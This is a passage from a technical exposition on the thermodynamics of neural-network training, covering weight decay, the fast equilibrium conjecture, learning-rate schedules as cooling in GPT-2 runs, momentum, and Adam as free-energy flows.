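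Without weight decay, nothing balances the outward push of SGD, and the weights grow without limit, as *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) illustrates for a loss with two weights. If the noise persists, the formula for $r$ implies that the effective step size falls as $1/(s\sqrt{2k})$, whatever the value of $\eta$. The runs therefore cool without any reduction in $\eta$, and their weights have no stationary distribution.

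Li and colleagues found that the weights kept moving even with weight decay. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 8,000 epochs, the distance between two snapshots of the weights kept growing with the time between them, until it was about equal to the length of the weight vector. The training and test errors had levelled off long before. This led them to propose the fast equilibrium conjecture, that after a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\gamma)$, the distribution of the network's outputs on any given input no longer depends on where training started.

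To test it, they trained a small digit classifier 500 times under each of three schedules that ended with the same $\eta\gamma$. The average errors became nearly equal. The distributions of predictions on test images also looked more alike with more runs, as expected if the remaining differences were sampling error. In another experiment, they divided $\eta$ by 10 and multiplied $\gamma$ by 10 in an image classifier that had already settled. Its recovery time was almost proportional to $1/(\eta\gamma)$.

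A network's outputs can settle while its weights keep moving, because the outputs are a function of the weights, and applying a function to two distributions can never increase the relative entropy between them. Take the two-weight network with output $ab$ and weight decay, whose two minima compute the same function. If all runs have settled around one minimum, their relative entropy to the full Gibbs distribution is still about $\log 2$, but the distribution of $ab$ is already correct. Convergence in function space can therefore avoid the exponentially long waiting times caused by barriers between equivalent minima. Barriers between solutions that compute different functions remain, and the conjecture requires them to be unimportant.

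Sadrtdinov and colleagues review later work that supports the role of $\eta\gamma$. In 2022, Yi Wang and Zhiren Wang studied the stationary distribution on the sphere, and in 2024, Atli Kosson and colleagues extended the balance of lengths to modern optimisers such as AdamW.

A network that fits every training image can fail to settle. As its gradients vanish, weight decay keeps shrinking $r$, which raises the effective step size until training becomes unstable. Li and colleagues trained a residual network on 1,000 images with the full batch and saw it alternate between perfect accuracy and high loss. So the steady cooling of the wide network in the May 2025 study depended on holding $r$ fixed.

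### Learning-rate schedules as cooling

Most large models train with a learning rate that changes over time. In the free-energy picture this changes the temperature, so the Gibbs distribution moves and the runs have to follow it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, describe the loss of a language model as a river valley. A simple version with two weights is

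$$L(x,y)=c(y)+\tfrac12a(y)\,x^2,$$

where $x$ runs across the valley and $y$ along the river. The runs quickly reach equilibrium across the valley while they drift slowly downstream.

With isotropic noise, each direction across the valley adds $T/2$ to the mean loss, whatever its curvature. The loss should therefore contain a part proportional to the learning rate. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 10,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, and over the last 1,000 steps they lowered the rate to various final values $\eta_{\min}$. Except at small $\eta_{\min}$, the final loss closely followed

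$$3.145+110\,\eta_{\min}.$$

Cooling from 0.0006 to 0.0001 thus lowers the loss by 0.055. The line is good evidence that the noise across the valley settles quickly, but it does not show that the distribution is Gibbs, because in a quadratic valley with constant noise, SGD's excess loss is proportional to $\eta$ for small steps even when the noise is anisotropic and drives currents. From the slope, the researchers also estimated that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the total, run across the valley. They assumed equal noise in all these directions and used a simplified model of the optimiser.

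The lowest loss occurred at $\eta_{\min}\approx0.00005$ instead of zero. A smaller learning rate means a lower temperature but also slower motion, so the runs cannot keep up with rapid cooling. For one direction with curvature $\lambda$ and batch noise of variance $c$, one can calculate the best compromise. A step takes the variance $V$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)^2V+\eta^2c$, which is smallest at $\eta=\lambda V/(\lambda^2V+c)$. With this choice $1/V$ grows by $\lambda^2/c$ at every step. Starting from equilibrium at a small learning rate $\eta_0$, the best schedule is approximately

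$$\eta_k=\frac{\eta_0/2}{1+k\,\eta_0\lambda/2}.$$

The best schedule halves the learning rate at once and then decays it like $1/k$, as in the schedule that Li, Tai and E derived in 2015. A simulation with 10,000 equal directions confirmed the initial halving and the predicted time scale. A real network has many curvatures, each with its own best schedule, so no single schedule is best for all of them.

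The free energy also predicts a force along the river. Averaging over $x$ at temperature $T$ gives an effective loss of

$$c(y)+\frac T2\log a(y),$$

so noise pushes the runs towards wider parts of the valley. To look for this force, Liu and colleagues compared runs at stable learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 that all ended at 0.0006. Without the force, the loss should depend only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The three curves nearly coincided, with slightly lower losses for the smaller rates. The researchers infer that the valley narrows slightly downstream, so that noise holds the runs back a little. But the runs with smaller rates also needed more steps to reach the same sum and saw more text, which could explain the difference. All of the runs covered only early training.

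### Momentum

Momentum replaces the latest gradient by a running average $m$ of past gradients. In the form that Itin uses, but without weight decay,

$$m_{k+1}=\beta m_k+(1-\beta)\,g_k,\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,m_{k+1},$$

where $\beta$ is often 0.9. With $\kappa=(1-\beta)/\eta$, the corresponding approximation in continuous time is

$$d\theta=-m\,dt,\qquad dm=\kappa(\nabla L-m)\,dt+\kappa\sqrt{\eta/B}\;C^{1/2}\,dW .$$

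Noise now enters through $m$ and reaches the weights only indirectly. For isotropic noise, the joint density $f(\theta,m)$ obeys

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}=\nabla_\theta\cdot(mf)-\kappa\,\nabla_m\cdot(f\,\nabla L)+\kappa\,\nabla_m\cdot\big(mf+\kappa T\,\nabla_mf\big).$$

The first two terms describe motion without friction, like that of a planet round the sun. They conserve both the entropy and the total energy $L+\|m\|^2/(2\kappa)$. The last term contains the friction and the noise. If $F$ is the mean total energy minus $T$ times the entropy of $f$, then

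$$\frac{dF}{dt}=-\int\|m+\kappa T\,\nabla_m\log f\|^2f\;d\theta\,dm .$$

This free energy still never rises, but the motion is no longer steepest descent in $W_2$, because part of it follows the contours of the energy. The free energy of the weights alone can rise temporarily, for example when momentum carries runs through a minimum and up the other side. Probability circulates between $\theta$ and $m$ even at equilibrium, so the sign of $m$ must be flipped when a recorded run is reversed to test for detailed balance.

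With momentum, the stationary density is proportional to $e^{-(L+\|m\|^2/(2\kappa))/T}$, so the weights follow the same Gibbs distribution as without momentum, at temperature $T=\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$. Many programs add the new gradient without the factor $1-\beta$, which makes the temperature $1/(1-\beta)$ times as high, or ten times as high for $\beta=0.9$.

In a quadratic valley, one can also solve the discrete algorithm exactly. Its stationary variance is

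$$V=\frac T\lambda\cdot\frac1{1-\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta}{2(1+\beta)}} .$$

At $\eta\lambda=1$, plain SGD has twice the variance of the Gibbs distribution, while averaging with $\beta=0.9$ leaves an excess of only 2.7%.

The loss of a real network is not quadratic, and the gradients in the running average come from earlier weights, where the curvature was different. Itin derived an exact identity for the difference between the curvature along the network's updates and its value for a quadratic loss. The identity splits this difference into terms for changes in curvature, correlations with old gradients and remaining drift. Itin measured every term in 28 runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In networks with a smooth activation function, the curvature along the updates was lower than the quadratic theory predicts, and the change in curvature accounted for the difference within the measurement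 error. Networks with rectified linear units showed additional effects from the kinks in their activation functions, and in some settings the correlation with old gradients also mattered. As Itin points out, agreement with an exact identity shows that the terms were accounted for correctly, and any simpler approximation needs its own test.

### Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. It divides the running average of a weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Let $P$ be the diagonal matrix of these square roots. If $P$ changes slowly and we leave out momentum, the approximating equation is

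$$d\theta=-P^{-1}\nabla L\,dt+\sqrt{\eta/B}\;P^{-1}C^{1/2}\,dW .$$

The drift is steepest descent on the loss if a small move $d\theta$ has squared length $d\theta^\top P\,d\theta$. For the drift and noise together to be steepest descent on a free energy in this metric, the noise covariance would have to be $2TP^{-1}$, but it is $\frac\eta B\,P^{-1}CP^{-1}$. These are equal only if $C$ is proportional to $P$.

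The free-energy flow needs $P$ to match $C$, and Adam does not meet this condition. When noise dominates the gradients, the diagonal entries of Adam's $P$ are close to $\sqrt{C_{ii}/B}$, so $P^2$, rather than $P$, matches the diagonal of $C/B$. If $C$ is diagonal, Adam gives every weight noise of the same strength. In a valley whose axes are the individual weights, weight $i$ then has temperature $\eta P_{ii}/2$, compared with $\eta C_{ii}/(2B)$, or $\eta P_{ii}^2/2$, under plain SGD. If the noise variances of two weights differ by a factor of 100, their temperatures differ by a factor of 100 under SGD but only 10 under Adam.

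Smaller temperature differences can mean weaker currents. For example, suppose a valley has the Hessian $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ and the two weights have independent noise of variance 1 and 16. In the time the slowest deviation takes to shrink by a factor of $e$, the stationary entropy production is 3.5 under SGD and 0.65 under this approximation to Adam, so the approximation weakens the current but does not eliminate it.

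Itin makes a similar approximation for AdamW, which is Adam with a separate weight-decay step, by freezing $P$ at one point in training and keeping the momentum. AdamW then becomes ordinary momentum in the rescaled weights $P^{1/2}\theta$. This leaves out the fact that $P$ changes along the path and depends on the same batch as the gradient. Liu and colleagues instead replace Adam by sign descent, which moves every weight by $\eta$ against the sign of its batch gradient. For small steps, the mean loss in a quadratic valley is then proportional to $\eta$ times the standard deviation of the noise, whereas under SGD it is proportional to $\eta$ times the variance. Their straight line for GPT-2 is consistent with both formulas, because both are linear in $\eta$ and they varied only the learning rate. Varying the batch size would distinguish the two, since quadrupling the batch should halve this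 part of the loss under sign descent and quarter it under SGD.
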